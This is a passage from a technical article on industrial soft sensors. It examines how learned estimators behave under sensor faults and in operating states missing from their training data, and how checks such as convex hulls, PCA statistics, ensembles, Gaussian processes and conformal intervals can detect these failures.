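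All three lowered the error ratio but also made the model less accurate with healthy sensors. The percentages below compare each version with ordinary TST, using the paper's averages over the nine datasets.

| Training | Error with healthy sensors | Error ratio | Error under faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | baseline | 1.72 | baseline |
| Input dropout | +27% | 1.48 | +10% |
| Adversarial | +33% | 1.25 | −3% |
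| Fault-based pretraining | +20% | 1.27 | −11% |

The last column shows less improvement than the ratios. Adversarial training barely reduced the actual error under faults, and its ratio is better mostly because its error without faults was higher. On heart rate, faults raised the ordinary model's error from 6.9 to 12.5 beats per minute and the adversarially trained model's from 13.1 to 15.4, so the adversarially trained model had a better ratio but a larger error in both conditions. CatBoost, with no special training, had a 12% lower error under faults than the best of the three protected transformers.

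The accuracy a method loses with healthy sensors can vary between tests. In the original tests of fault-based pretraining, on racing data, the pretrained model was at least as accurate with healthy sensors as one without pretraining. In MuViS-C, which used data from the same racing event but different inputs and network settings, pretraining raised the error with healthy sensors from 0.112 to 0.148 metres per second.

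Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on healthy data much less in SensorFault-Bench. On the Beijing data, it cut the worst-scenario ratio by 0.14 on average and raised the squared error on healthy data by only about 1%. It improved both measures on the wind turbine but made the ratio slightly worse on freeway traffic. Tuning probably explains part of the difference between the studies. Windmann and colleagues chose all settings by the error on healthy data, which favours mild versions of the method, whereas Brandt and colleagues also rewarded stability under a few sample faults.

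The most direct approach is *fault augmentation*, which adds simulated faults to the training data. To avoid training on the eight test scenarios, Windmann and colleagues used seven related but different kinds of fault. The benefit was small. The worst-scenario ratio fell consistently only on freeway traffic, by 0.025 in the main run, while on Beijing air and the wind turbine the effect changed sign between random seeds. The healthy error hardly changed.

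A method that reduces a model's error on healthy data can make the model more vulnerable to sensor faults. One popular technique rescales each channel by its own average and spread over the input window, then reverses the scaling on the forecast. On freeway traffic data, it reduced the healthy error but raised the worst-scenario ratio by 0.27. A stuck or drifting sensor changes the average and spread, which may distort the whole forecast for that channel, although the experiment did not isolate this cause.

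### Input dropout with a fault detector

Input dropout did worst of the three in the general test, but it did best when Brandt and colleagues assumed that a reliable detector had found the broken sensor. The faulty channel could then be set to its training average, which is the kind of gap the model had been trained to handle. The model's error ratio fell to 1.034, against 1.72 for the ordinary transformer and 1.36 for XGBoost with the same replacement. Its actual error was 24% lower than the ordinary transformer's.

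The test did not use a real fault detector, and a late or mistaken one would reduce the benefit. The dropout model's error is also 27% larger than the other model's when all the sensors work. On these averages, the dropout model would have the lower overall error only if a channel were out of service more than about 40% of the time. A plant with a prompt, accurate detector could avoid most of the extra error by keeping both models and switching to the dropout model only after the detector finds a fault.

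### From stored data to a moving car

Both benchmarks use simulated faults, and each test applies only one type at a time. A fault's severity on the benchmark scale does not indicate how often it occurs in practice. Windmann and colleagues therefore recommend checking the results against recorded faults from the specific system.

Stored data also cannot show what happens when a controller acts on a wrong estimate, because the controller's action changes the physical process and therefore the next readings. Brandt and colleagues tested their pretraining method in a closed loop, using a modified Lexus LC 500 that drove itself around a test track. A learned soft sensor estimated the sideslip angle, the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves, and the controller used that estimate to drive. The team then corrupted one wheel-speed signal at a time.

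With an ordinary model, the safety driver had to take over a few seconds into the first attempt. On the second, a bias in the signal caused large estimation errors, and the car crossed the virtual track limits. Setting the signal to its average had little effect. The pretrained model kept the car stable through all three wheel-speed faults, but not when the forward-velocity signal failed. This small demonstration used one car and artificial faults, but it shows that such estimation errors can be large enough to have physical consequences.

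Walking robots have a similar problem, because a failed sensor can make them fall. Skand, Pandit and colleagues (2025) address it in *Simple Masked Training Strategies Yield Control Policies That Are Robust* by masking sensor inputs while the controller learns, much as input dropout does for soft sensors.

### The same faults for physical and learned models

A direct test is to give a physical and a learned estimator the same faulty readings and compare their errors. Such comparisons are hard to find, and the closest studies each cover only part of the question.

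In *Neural net modeling of equilibria in NSTX-U*, Wai, Boyer and Kolemen (2022) trained a neural network to reproduce the output of a physics code that calculates the plasma's shape from magnetic sensors in a fusion experiment at Princeton. They then set each of the 75 magnetic probes to zero in turn and averaged the results. The median error in the plasma's outer radius rose from 3.5 to 8.3 millimetres, and the median errors in other measures of its shape and position grew by factors of about 2 to 4, even though training had included light input dropout (1%). The team reported no equivalent test of the physics code, so the result doesn't show which of the two is more robust.

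Two other studies gave both kinds of model the same faults, but they measured how well the models help to identify a fault rather than how accurate their estimates remain. *Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) used a physical and a learned model alongside a simulated oilfield to decide why a sensor had deviated. The classification score with the physical model alone was almost the same as with both models. It was 0.05 lower with the learned model alone and at least 0.239 lower with neither. The physical model therefore helped more, but the learned model alone still provided most of the benefit. The simulation may favour the physical model, because equations generate the data.

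The results for aircraft were more mixed. *Physics based fault detection for aircraft angle of attack sensor* compares detectors for the sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the reading drifted steadily, two physics-based methods raised the alarm after about 0.2 seconds and the learned methods after 0.4. But with noisy sensors, a recurrent neural network performed better and gave fewer false alarms.

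For batteries, the hardest case in MuViS-C, *Observability analysis and state estimation of lithium-ion batteries* (2015) combined a physical model with a Kalman filter, an algorithm that keeps correcting the model's prediction with new measurements. A constant 100-milliampere error in the current sensor led to a 2.8% error in the estimated charge. A more advanced filter could estimate the sensor's bias along with the charge, without any extra sensor. If both the current and voltage sensors were biased, though, the filter could not determine which had caused the mismatch between prediction and measurement. The 2.8% error cannot be compared with the ninefold increase in MuViS-C, because the battery, the faults and the error measure all differ.

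A physical filter also requires a model of how the sensor reading depends on the true state. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning-Assisted State Estimation for Degrading System Considering Sensor Degradation Impacts* reports that standard filters often fail to track the state when the sensor wears out, because that relationship keeps changing. It proposes a hybrid in which a neural network learns the changing relationship while the filter still tracks the machine's wear.

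## What learned models predict in operating states they never saw

A soft sensor can also fail while every instrument works correctly, if the plant moves to an operating point that the training data do not cover. A reading may go beyond its past range, as when the hot flow into the tank, usually 8 to 12 litres a minute, rises to 30. Or every reading may stay within its past range while the combination is new. The prediction depends mostly on the type of model when a reading is out of range, and also on which inputs moved together in the training data when only the combination is new.

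### Readings beyond the past range

Suppose the hot flow into the tank rises to 30 and then 40 litres a minute, while the cold flow stays at 10. The table compares the energy balance with what several learned models would predict.

| Model | Hot flow 30 | Hot flow 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy balance (true value) | 65 °C | 68 °C |
| Regression line, T = 35 + 1.5 F1 | 80 °C | 95 °C |
| Straight line continuing from the edge of the data | 75 °C | 87 °C |
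| Decision tree | 52.7 °C | 52.7 °C |
| Gaussian process with a common kernel | about 50 °C | about 50 °C |

The true curve flattens because the mixture can never be hotter than the 80 °C inlet. Each extra litre a minute of hot water raises the mixture's temperature by 1.24 °C at a flow of 12 litres a minute, but by only 0.24 °C at 40. The training data hardly show this flattening, since the curve is almost straight between 8 and 12 litres a minute.

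Some errors are also easier to notice than others. A temperature of 87 °C is hotter than the hot inlet, so a simple check for impossible values would reject it. The tree's 52.7 °C is 15 degrees too low at a flow of 40, but the check would miss this error because the tank has often been at that temperature.

### Neural networks

A neural network builds its output from many copies of a simple function called the activation. The popular ReLU activation returns zero for a negative input and the input itself for a positive one. A ReLU network is therefore made of a finite number of straight pieces joined together. As the input moves further in any one direction, the output must eventually follow a straight line.

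Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved how quickly this happens for a network with two layers, trained by gradient descent on the squared error. Start at the origin, where all inputs are zero, and move out in any direction v to the point tv. For a further step of any size h > 0,

f(tv + hv) − f(tv) → β h as t → ∞,

where β is a constant slope that depends on the direction and the training data. The gap between the network's slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

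The proof assumes an idealised network that is infinitely wide, starts from suitably scaled random weights and trains in infinitely small steps. Real networks behave much the same way. Xu and colleagues tested networks with different depths, widths and learning rates, and straight lines fitted to their predictions outside the training data always had an R² above 0.99. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product*, extended the theorem to networks with more layers. They also showed that networks which multiply signals together can follow a polynomial instead of a straight line. That would not help with the tank, because any rising polynomial eventually passes 80 °C.

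Networks with other activation functions extrapolate differently. In *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering*, Kumar (2025) simulated the ground under a building settling by 100(1 − e^(−0.5t)) millimetres after t years. Kumar trained three networks on 20 observations from the first two years. The networks differed only in their activation function, and all fitted the data to within about 2 to 3 millimetres.

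The true settlement at year 10 is 99.3 millimetres, but the ReLU network predicted about 290. The tanh and sigmoid networks, whose S-shaped activations level off at both ends, predicted 60 to 61 millimetres, slightly less than the 63 millimetres the ground had already settled by year 2. The data and the fit were practically the same for all three networks, so the choice of activation function determined whether they predicted too much settlement or too little.

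The ReLU network's tail was also too steep, rising by about 28 millimetres a year on average after the data ended, while the true curve was rising by only 18 millimetres a year where the data ended. The 75 and 87 °C in the tank table are based on a line that leaves the data at the correct slope, so a real network could do worse.

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained networks on the function x² between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the output of a network using GELU, an activation function common in transformers, grew in both directions. A single GELU unit grows almost linearly in one direction and stays near zero in the other, but the network combined some units that grew to the left with others that grew to the right. At x = 200, the network predicted about 1,100, while the true value is 40,000. Outputs also grew on both sides in 14 of 15 networks with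 different widths and random initializations.

The sigmoid network's predictions levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, although the highest value in its training data was 9. An engineer therefore cannot work out where a network's predictions will level off just from knowing that its activation does.

These results apply to networks whose output has no built-in limit. In earlier experiments cited by Rocha and colleagues, networks with many inputs instead drifted towards a constant close to the best single guess for the training data. LSTM networks, which process time series, can also saturate. Rocha and colleagues consider drift towards a constant more dangerous in some respects, because people are less likely to question a plausible middling value than one that keeps growing.

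### Tree ensembles

A regression tree sorts its inputs into groups, called leaves, and predicts the average training output in each leaf. Its predictions therefore always stay within the range of the training outputs. Any hot flow above the last threshold falls into the same leaf, so the tree in the table gives the same prediction at 30 and 40.

Ensembles such as XGBoost add up many trees, and no exact limit of this kind applies to the sum. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate*, tested whether such a limit holds in practice. They trained 48 ensembles on individual series and used them to forecast the much larger total. The highest prediction was 0.95 times the largest training value.

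If that ceiling holds and the true value is g times the largest training value, the prediction must be too low by at least a fraction 1 − 1/g of the true value. For g = 1.15 this is 13%, but Islam and Mohammed found that the models already missed about a third of the total at that value of g. A leaf averages its training examples, so the real ceiling is lower than the largest training value. An option in the LightGBM package that fits a line inside each leaf reduced the problem only partly and inconsistently. Rescaling each series before training brought the target back into the range of the data and prevented the collapse.

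*Explainable AI for Solar PV Power Forecasting* (2026) calls poor extrapolation beyond the training data the main weakness of tree ensembles. It says this matters when a solar plant is extended, its equipment ages or it has weather it has not had before. If an extension doubles the plant's capacity, for example, an ensemble trained on the old output will keep forecasting values near the old maximum.

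The flat response that probably helped tree ensembles in the sensor-fault tests makes them less accurate when an extreme reading is real. Suppose the tank's hot-water meter reads 30. If the meter is faulty and the real flow is 10, the outlet is at 50 °C. The tree is off by 2.7 degrees, while the energy balance predicts 65 °C and the regression line 80 °C. If the flow really is 30, the energy balance is exactly right and the tree's prediction is more than 12 degrees too low.

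No model that receives only these two flow readings can be right in both cases. A design that ignores extreme readings does well only when most of them are faults, so a benchmark that contains only faults will favour it.

### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process makes predictions from assumed correlations between operating points. A function called the kernel sets how strong these correlations are, and in the most common kernels they fall towards zero with distance. The prediction at a point x is

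μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ (y − m).

Here m is the prior mean, the model's prediction before it has any data, and y holds the training values. The vector k(x) contains the covariances between x and the training points, K contains those among the training points, and σ² is the noise variance. Far from the data, k(x) is almost zero, so the prediction is close to m.

For the tank, m might be the average recorded temperature, about 50 °C. With a squared-exponential kernel and a length scale of 4 litres a minute, the correlation between a flow of 30 and the nearest recorded flow of 12 is

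exp(−18² / (2 × 4²)) ≈ 0.00004.

The records then have practically no influence on the prediction. A longer length scale would delay the return to the mean but not prevent it.

Unlike an ordinary network or tree, a Gaussian process also calculates a variance. This rises towards its prior value as the input moves away from the training data, so it can serve as a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) uses this property to improve trees by putting a Gaussian process in each leaf and giving it more weight as the input moves away from that leaf's training points.

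In *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026) call standard kernels poorly suited to extrapolation and propose learning the mean and covariance from earlier examples of the same kind of process. On atmospheric data with a seasonal cycle and a rising trend, their method had 21% lower error than an expert-designed kernel. It should help most when earlier runs covered operating states that are new to the current run.

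Whether a learned model's variance warns of unfamiliar operating states depends on the details of the method. Lin and colleagues found that a simpler way of extending their learned kernel made the variance shrink toward zero far from the reference points, so the predicted uncertainty was lowest where the model had the least data. They had to add a correction that restores the ordinary kernel in those regions.

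### New combinations of familiar readings

A model with many inputs can be extrapolating even when each reading looks normal. Kumar gives the example of predicting whether soil will liquefy in an earthquake from the strength of the shaking, the stiffness of the soil, the depth of the groundwater and the distance to a waterway. Each of these values may be ordinary at a new site, even if no site in the data had the same combination. Each additional input makes such gaps more likely.

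In a factory, the control system creates many of these gaps. Suppose the tank should stay at 50 °C, so a controller always keeps the hot flow equal to the cold flow. As demand changes, both flows move between 8 and 12, but they move together and every record says 50 °C. Then someone changes the setting to 12 litres a minute of hot water and 8 of cold. The outlet is now at

(80 × 12 + 20 × 8) / 20 = 56 °C.

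A tree trained on the records gives 50 °C, because it has no other value to return. A linear model has a different problem. Any formula of the form

T = 50 + c (F1 − F2)

fits every record perfectly, whatever the value of c. At the new setting, c = 1.5 gives the correct 56 °C, c = 0 gives 50 °C and c = −1.5 gives 44 °C. The records do not even determine whether more hot water makes the tank hotter. Ridge regression would choose c = 0 because that is the smallest coefficient. In ordinary least squares, small measurement errors would decide, and they could produce either sign.

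More flexible models need even more varied data. Xu and colleagues proved that their idealised ReLU network learns a linear relation correctly everywhere if it has enough training data extending in all directions from the origin. In their experiments, extrapolation became much worse when one input stayed constant during training or took only positive values. The tank's original records are close to the first case, because the cold flow always stayed near 10.

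Statisticians call records from a plant's normal running "happenstance data", as opposed to data from a planned experiment. Box (1996), in *Quality Quandaries*, warns that a regression on such data may predict future values well and still be "totally misleading" about causes. According to slides from the process-analysis company ProSensus, a soft sensor that only monitors the plant can use correlations in happenstance data, but a model used to change the plant's settings needs data in which the inputs varied independently. Getting such data usually requires deliberate tests, which cost money and disturb production.

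Soft sensors do not always need data with independent variation, though. Kresta, Marlin and MacGregor studied soft sensors whose estimates feed a controller and concluded that data recorded without feedback control are usually unsuitable for building them. Engineers should instead, they concluded, collect the data under a control scheme as close as possible to the final one. The model then learns the combinations of readings it will meet in use. It may stop working when the plant changes its control scheme, even if the equipment and the range of each reading stay the same.

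### Models that get the direction wrong

Ordinary operation can hide the effect of an input. People heat buildings when it is cold and cool them when it is hot, so even several years of data contain almost no examples of heating in summer. In *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling*, Di Natale, Svetozarevic and colleagues (2021) trained an LSTM network on data from such a building. It fitted the training data better than a simple physical model did. But when they varied its heating and cooling inputs, it predicted higher temperatures with the cooling on than with the heating on.

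A later study of several rooms, *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022), found similar reversals in an LSTM and a physics-informed network. A plain linear model did not capture the full effect of heating and cooling, but it kept them in the right order.

Such a reversal matters most when a controller uses the model. The gain is the change in output per unit change in input, and the controller divides the desired change in output by the gain to decide how far to move the input. Suppose the hot and cold flows into the tank are both 10 litres a minute and the controller wants to raise the temperature from 50 to 53 °C. With the correct gain of 1.5 °C per litre a minute, it increases the hot flow by 2 litres a minute, and the tank reaches 52.7 °C. If the model's gain is 0.1, it increases the hot flow by 30 litres a minute, and the tank reaches 68 °C.

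With a gain of −1.5, the controller removes 2 litres a minute and the tank cools to 46.7 °C. If it measures that temperature and repeats the calculation, it removes another 4.2 litres a minute and the tank falls to about 36 °C, so each correction makes the error larger.

In the early 2000s, Turner and Guiver argued in *The State Space Bounded Derivative Network* that neural networks should never directly control a manufacturing plant. One reason was that networks built from S-shaped functions contain regions where the gain is almost zero, and nothing in the design prevents the gain from having the wrong sign. An earlier remedy constrained the gain during training but checked only a small sample of possible inputs. They also objected that the slope of a trained network often depends more on where the data were dense than on how the process behaves.

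Their alternative constrains the gain everywhere. It replaces the tanh activation with its integral, log cosh, and adds a linear term. With one input, a simplified version is

y = b + a x + v log cosh(w x + c),

and its gain is

dy/dx = a + v w tanh(w x + c).

Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the gain lies between a − |v w| and a + |v w|. If the training algorithm keeps a greater than |v w|, the gain is positive for every input. In the paper's example, y = log cosh(x) + 1.1x, the gain ranges from 0.1 to 2.1. Far from the data, tanh is almost constant, so the model continues in a nearly straight line.

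Turner and Guiver worked for AspenTech, which sold a controller based on this network, and their paper gives arguments and examples rather than a count of failures in real plants. The mathematical guarantee holds regardless, but it does not ensure accurate extrapolation. An engineer has to know the correct sign and sensible limits in advance, and the model can still get the size of an effect wrong. If it left the tank's training data at the correct slope and continued in a straight line, it would predict 87 °C at a hot flow of 40, the same as in the table.

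### Two refinery units after a change in operation

*Data-based Design of Inferential Sensors for Petrochemical Industry* shows the effect in a working plant, the Slovak refinery where the advanced soft sensors drifted away from the measurements. All the sensors in the study are linear in their inputs, so the problem is not specific to neural networks. In the cracking unit, the simple reference sensor uses three inputs, which are the pressure and temperature at the bottom of a distillation column and the ratio of heating to feed, while the six advanced sensors use 4 to 11.

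The study also covers a second unit, which treats heavy oil with hydrogen to remove impurities. There the reference has one input, and the advanced sensors have 12 or more. The table gives root-mean-square errors on test data, so lower is better. For "later data", the team trained the sensors on the first half of the records and tested them on the second half. For "random split", they mixed the two periods and averaged the errors over 50 splits.

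| Method | Cracking unit, later data | Hydrogen unit, random split | Hydrogen unit, later data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference sensor | 0.117 | 0.105 | 0.114 |
| Ordinary least squares | 0.120 | 0.086 | 0.184 |
| Principal components | 0.096 | 0.087 | 0.103 |
| Partial least squares | 0.104 | 0.085 | 0.158 |
| LASSO | 0.099 | 0.086 | 0.145 |
| Subset selection | 0.099 | 0.086 | 0.190 |
| Subset selection with cross-validation | 0.099 | 0.087 | 0.182 |

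In the cracking unit, the drift affected only the last part of the test period, and five of the six advanced sensors still had a lower error than the reference over the whole second half. The hydrogen unit gives stronger evidence. All six advanced sensors beat the reference by 17 to 19% on random splits, but five of them were 27 to 67% worse than the reference on later data.

A random train-test split hides a model's errors in unseen operating states because it puts samples from every operating period into both sets. Kumar describes the same mistake with soil measurements. Test points 20 to 50 metres from training points on the same site share much of the same geology, so a good score does not show that the model will work at a new site.

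The number of inputs does not fully explain the results. The principal-components sensor used 24 inputs in the hydrogen unit and still had the lowest error on later data. Its method discards directions in which the inputs barely varied, where the records give the least information about the coefficients. This may have kept its error low, although the study did not test that.

The refinery had already noticed that the reference sensor's estimates also departed from the laboratory results after changes in the feedstock and operating conditions. The sensor's single input is a temperature corrected for pressure with the Clausius–Clapeyron equation, a physical law that relates a liquid's boiling point to its pressure. The sensor's relative stability may therefore come from its simplicity, the physics in its input, or both.

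## Why the error raises no alarm, and which checks can detect it

A learned model is a formula that returns a number for any input. The regression line from the tank gives 95 °C at a hot flow of 40 by the same calculation that gives 50 °C at 10. The calculation doesn't compare the new reading with the training data unless an engineer adds that comparison.

The wrong estimate often looks normal too. The decision tree gave 52.7 °C when the tank was at 68 °C, and the stuck meter led to an estimate of 50 °C, the tank's usual temperature. The true value arrives late or never. *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (Zong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes soft sensors that drift away from the process after a change of feedstock, a repair or a new control policy. Sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining can take hours or days, and during that time the wrong estimate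 can affect control, alarms and production schedules.

A useful check therefore has to work without the true value. Two cases from the tank show what such a check can detect. In both, the tree trained on equal flows of 8 to 12 litres a minute gives 50 °C, which is too low.

- New setting: the flows change to 12 hot and 8 cold, and both meters work.
- Stuck meter: the hot-water meter sticks at 10 while the real flow rises to 12, and the cold-water meter correctly reads 10.

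### Range limits and distance to the training data

The simplest check compares each reading with its own minimum and maximum in the training data, like the operating envelope in the US emissions rule. The new setting passes this check because 12 and 8 are both within the training range.

A distance check looks at the readings together. All the training records lie on the line where the flows are equal, and the distance from that line is

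|F1 − F2| / √2 = |12 − 8| / √2 ≈ 2.8.

If healthy meters disagree by only a few tenths of a litre a minute, a distance of 2.8 is easy to detect.

In the stuck-meter case, the readings are 10 and 10, so their distance from the line is zero. The training data contain the same pair from a healthy tank, so no check on this pair alone can distinguish the two situations. Watching the signal over time may help, because a frozen meter loses its usual noise. Also, if the cold flow later moves to 12, the pair (10, 12) lies 1.4 from the line.

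With more than two or three inputs, engineers need a general description of the training region. One option is the convex hull, the smallest region without dents or holes that contains all the training points. In two dimensions, it is the shape of a rubber band stretched around the points. A set of linear inequalities, A u ≤ b, describes the hull exactly, so a computer can easily test whether a new input u is inside.

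Kahrs and Marquardt used convex hulls to define the validity domain of a hybrid model in *Bewertung und iterative Verbesserung von rigoros-empirischen Hybridmodellen*, a German report that preceded their 2007 paper on the method. Their example was a simulated ethylene glycol plant. The model combined exact mass balances with three neural networks, one for each reaction rate. They counted an operating point as valid only if every network's inputs were inside the convex hull of that network's training data.

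The networks' inputs were concentrations in the reactor, so the hulls did not limit the plant's settings directly. All 50 training points had the same separator temperature, 335 K, yet the model also predicted reliably at other temperatures because the concentrations stayed within the hulls. But for changes in the feed's flow and composition, the model was valid only where there were data.

Kahrs and Marquardt then searched for settings with a higher yield, using the hulls as constraints. The yield rose from 42.8% to 47.7% at a separator temperature of about 350 K. After adding new measurements near that point and refitting the model, they reached 55.2%.

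They also note that the hull can give misleading results when it contains large gaps with no data or when the inputs to different networks are strongly correlated. They therefore recommend calculating confidence intervals as well, although these depend on a linearised model and on assumptions about measurement errors. Both criteria also assume that the physical equations are correct.

*Obey validity limits of data-driven models* describes a method for handling gaps in the data. If the tank ran only near 8 litres a minute in summer and near 12 in winter, the hull would include 10, where there are no records. The method first searches the data for holes and separate clusters. If it finds any, it replaces the hull with a one-class support vector machine, a model that learns a boundary around the data and can exclude the empty regions. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Diagnosis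 of Industrial Systems* (2025) uses the same kind of model to reject unfamiliar samples before fault diagnosis.

### Hotelling's T² and the squared prediction error

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a standard way to describe how many sensors vary together. It finds the directions in which the training readings varied most and keeps the first few. Let x be the new readings, m their training averages, P the matrix of directions kept and λⱼ the variance of the training data along direction j. Two statistics then measure how unusual x is:

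t = Pᵀ(x − m)

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + t₂²/λ₂ + …

SPE = ‖(x − m) − P t‖²

Hotelling's T² measures how far the readings have moved along the usual directions, and the squared prediction error (SPE) measures how far they have moved away from them. For the tank, the only direction kept is the one in which both flows rise together. The results below assume that the training flows were spread evenly between 8 and 12.

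| Readings (hot, cold) | T² | SPE |
|---|---|---|
| 12, 12: the edge of the training data | 3 | 0 |
| 14, 14: a higher load | 12 | 0 |
| 12, 8: the new setting | 0 | 8 |
| 10, 10: the stuck meter | 0 | 0 |

The SPE of 8 is the square of the distance, 2.8. A plant needs both statistics because neither measures what the other does. *FAULT RECONSTRUCTION APPROACH IN PRINCIPAL COMPONENT SUBSPACE* points out that only T² can detect sensor faults that preserve the normal correlations. An error that raises both of the tank's meter readings together would be one example.

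An engineer also has to choose an alarm limit for each statistic. If 99% of healthy readings stay below the limit, one reading a minute produces about 14 false alarms a day. Raising the limit reduces these alarms, but larger faults can then go undetected.

An alarm does not identify the cause either. Readings of 12 and 8 could come from a real new setting, a hot-water meter that reads 4 too high, or a cold-water meter that reads 4 too low. In *Identification of faulty sensors using principal component analysis*, Dunia, Qin and colleagues find the faulty sensor by reconstructing each sensor's reading from the others. In the tank, replacing the 12 with 8 restores the normal pattern, but so does replacing the 8 with 12. A pump signal that also read 12 would rule out a fault in the hot-water meter, but the cause could still be a faulty cold-water meter or a new setting. Dunia and colleagues note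 that few earlier methods considered that the plant itself might be in an abnormal state.

Replacing a sensor's reading with a value reconstructed from the other sensors also changes the covariance of the data, and therefore the correct alarm limits, as Lieftucht, Kruger and Irwin show in *Improved Diagnosis of Sensor Faults Using Multivariate Statistics*.

These methods can be hard to use in a real plant. In *Sensor validation and reconstruction*, Brooks and Bauer (2018) tried one of the few commercial products, which uses PCA, on data from a minerals processing plant with persistent sensor problems. The results were poor despite many attempts to improve them. Brooks and Bauer attributed the poor results to the choices an engineer has to make before running the algorithm, such as which data to select and how to filter them. They asked researchers to publish practical guidance on these choices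 with any new algorithm.

Sekila and Le Roux (2021) studied the practical problems on a much simpler process, a buffer tank for mining waste, in *Reconstructing faulty measurements at a tailings treatment surge tank*. They too describe the theory as well developed but its application as unresolved.

### When a reactor leaves its training region

In Chapter 5 of the NRC study, Hines and colleagues tested what happens to a learned model when the plant moves to a new operating state. They ran their two kernel regression models, built from high-power recordings, on data that included lower power. The table gives ranges across the sensors. Auto-sensitivity is a ratio, and the other values are percentages of each sensor's span.

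| Measure | High power | Outside the training region |
|---|---|---|
| Error score, three pressurizer sensors | 0.04–0.10 | 12.2–12.4 |
| Error score, six sensors in the larger model | 0.12–0.92 | 26.9–28.0 |
| Error score, its other three sensors | 0.03–0.05 | 1.04–1.06 |
| Smallest detectable drift, pressurizer | 0.20–0.36 | about 30 |
| Auto-sensitivity, pressurizer | 0.43–0.71 | 0.003–0.011 |

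When every stored state is far from the current readings, the nearest one gets almost all the weight, and the model keeps returning that state. With stored states of (8, 8), (10, 10) and (12, 12), the tank's flow meter and pump signal could both rise to 20 and the estimates would stay at 12. The auto-sensitivity is low in this case because the estimate hardly responds to any reading. A low value normally means that a faulty reading hardly affects its own estimate, so someone who checked only the auto-sensitivity could conclude that the model had improved.

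An auto-associative model has a reading to compare with each estimate, so the large residuals are visible, even if they make all the sensors look faulty. An ordinary soft sensor has no such residual because it has no reading of the quantity it estimates.

### Average uncertainty and uncertainty for each prediction

Hines and colleagues also estimated the models' uncertainty in two ways. The Monte Carlo method rebuilds the model many times from resampled training data and averages the variation over the operating region. This gives one number before the model goes into use, and later readings don't change it. The analytic method calculates a new uncertainty for each prediction, so the value can grow when the readings are unfamiliar. Hines and colleagues therefore expected only the analytic method to give a warning.

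The straight line from the tank shows both how such a warning works and why it can be too weak. Suppose an engineer fits the line to 20 records spread evenly between 8 and 12, with a typical error s of 0.3 °C. The standard error of a new prediction is

s √[1 + 1/n + (F1 − m)² / S],

where n is the number of records, m is their average flow and S, about 30 here, is the sum of the squared distances from that average. The 95% range is about ±0.6 °C at a flow of 10 and ±3.5 °C at 40. A fixed average would stay near ±0.6 °C at both. But at 40 the line is 27 degrees too high. The formula allows for uncertainty about the line's slope and height, and takes for granted that the true relation is a line.

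The study's figures do not show the contrast that its text describes. In the pressurizer model, both kinds of uncertainty rose from 0.07–0.21% of span to 24.4–24.7%. The higher values are about twice the model's error, and the total uncertainty includes the model's bias, so the calculation most likely used the actual errors on the new data. A soft sensor could not do this in operation, because calculating those errors requires the true values.

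Hines and colleagues also recommend a separate reliability score between 0 and 1. The score is 0 if the readings are outside the range of the training data. Otherwise, it depends on how similar the readings are to the closest stored state.

For the tank's new setting, both readings are within range, and the closest stored state, (10, 10), is 2.8 away. With the study's kernel and a bandwidth of 1, the similarity is exp(−2.8²/2), or about 0.02, and this low score correctly indicates that the prediction is unreliable. The stuck meter gets the maximum score of 1, so this check doesn't detect the fault.

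### Ensembles and Gaussian processes

A deep ensemble is a group of neural networks that start from different random weights and train separately. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains how the group produces an uncertainty. Each network m predicts a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ², and the total is

total variance = average of σₘ² + variance of μₘ.

The first term estimates the noise in the data and the second measures how much the networks disagree. The review calls deep ensembles the de facto gold standard for uncertainty in deep learning, although their advantage shrinks once the individual networks are well calibrated.

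As *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) points out, this calculation never compares a new input with the training inputs. It detects an unfamiliar input only if the networks' predictions happen to differ. For example, five networks might predict 85, 86, 87, 88 and 89 °C for the tank at a hot flow of 40, when the true temperature is 68 °C. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 1.4 °C because the networks all continue the same trend.

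Close agreement between networks can also be misleading in ordinary tests. *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) trained ten networks to replace a slow simulation of a car's bumper beam. Nine of them had errors between 2.45% and 2.50% on five simulations kept out of training. The ensemble was about twice as accurate as a single network with random dropout, but its uncertainty bands were much too narrow.

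A Gaussian process does compare inputs. In the notation of the previous section, its variance at a point x is

v(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The variance rises towards its prior value k(x, x) far from the data, which helps identify an unfamiliar input, but the interval can still be too narrow. If the prior standard deviation for the tank is 2 °C, the 95% interval far from the data is about 46 to 54 °C, and the true temperature of 68 °C is well outside it. The variance also depends only on where the inputs lie, so the readings (10, 10) from the stuck meter get the same small variance as they would from a working one.

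*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (2025) compared both approaches on a model of turbulent flow, with part of the input space left out of training. An exact Gaussian process gave the best uncertainty estimates, followed by a deep ensemble, which was overconfident at the edge of the training data. For several methods, the largest error was not at the point furthest from the data, so distance alone did not reliably predict error.

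Another approach computes a novelty score from a network's internal values. Researchers developed many of these scores for classification networks, and they do not always work well for regression networks, which predict a quantity. In *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict properties of materials, one adapted score achieved 0.509, hardly better than chance. Another score, the overall size of the internal values, explained about 1% of the variation in how much the error grew. An engineer should test such a score on the regression model itself before relying on it for alarms.

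### Conformal intervals

Conformal prediction adds an interval with a guarantee to any model. In its simplest form, it has three steps.

1. Keep some records out of training, and calculate the model's absolute error on each.
2. Sort the errors. For a 95% interval with 99 records, take the 95th smallest and call it q.
3. For each new prediction ŷ, report the interval from ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

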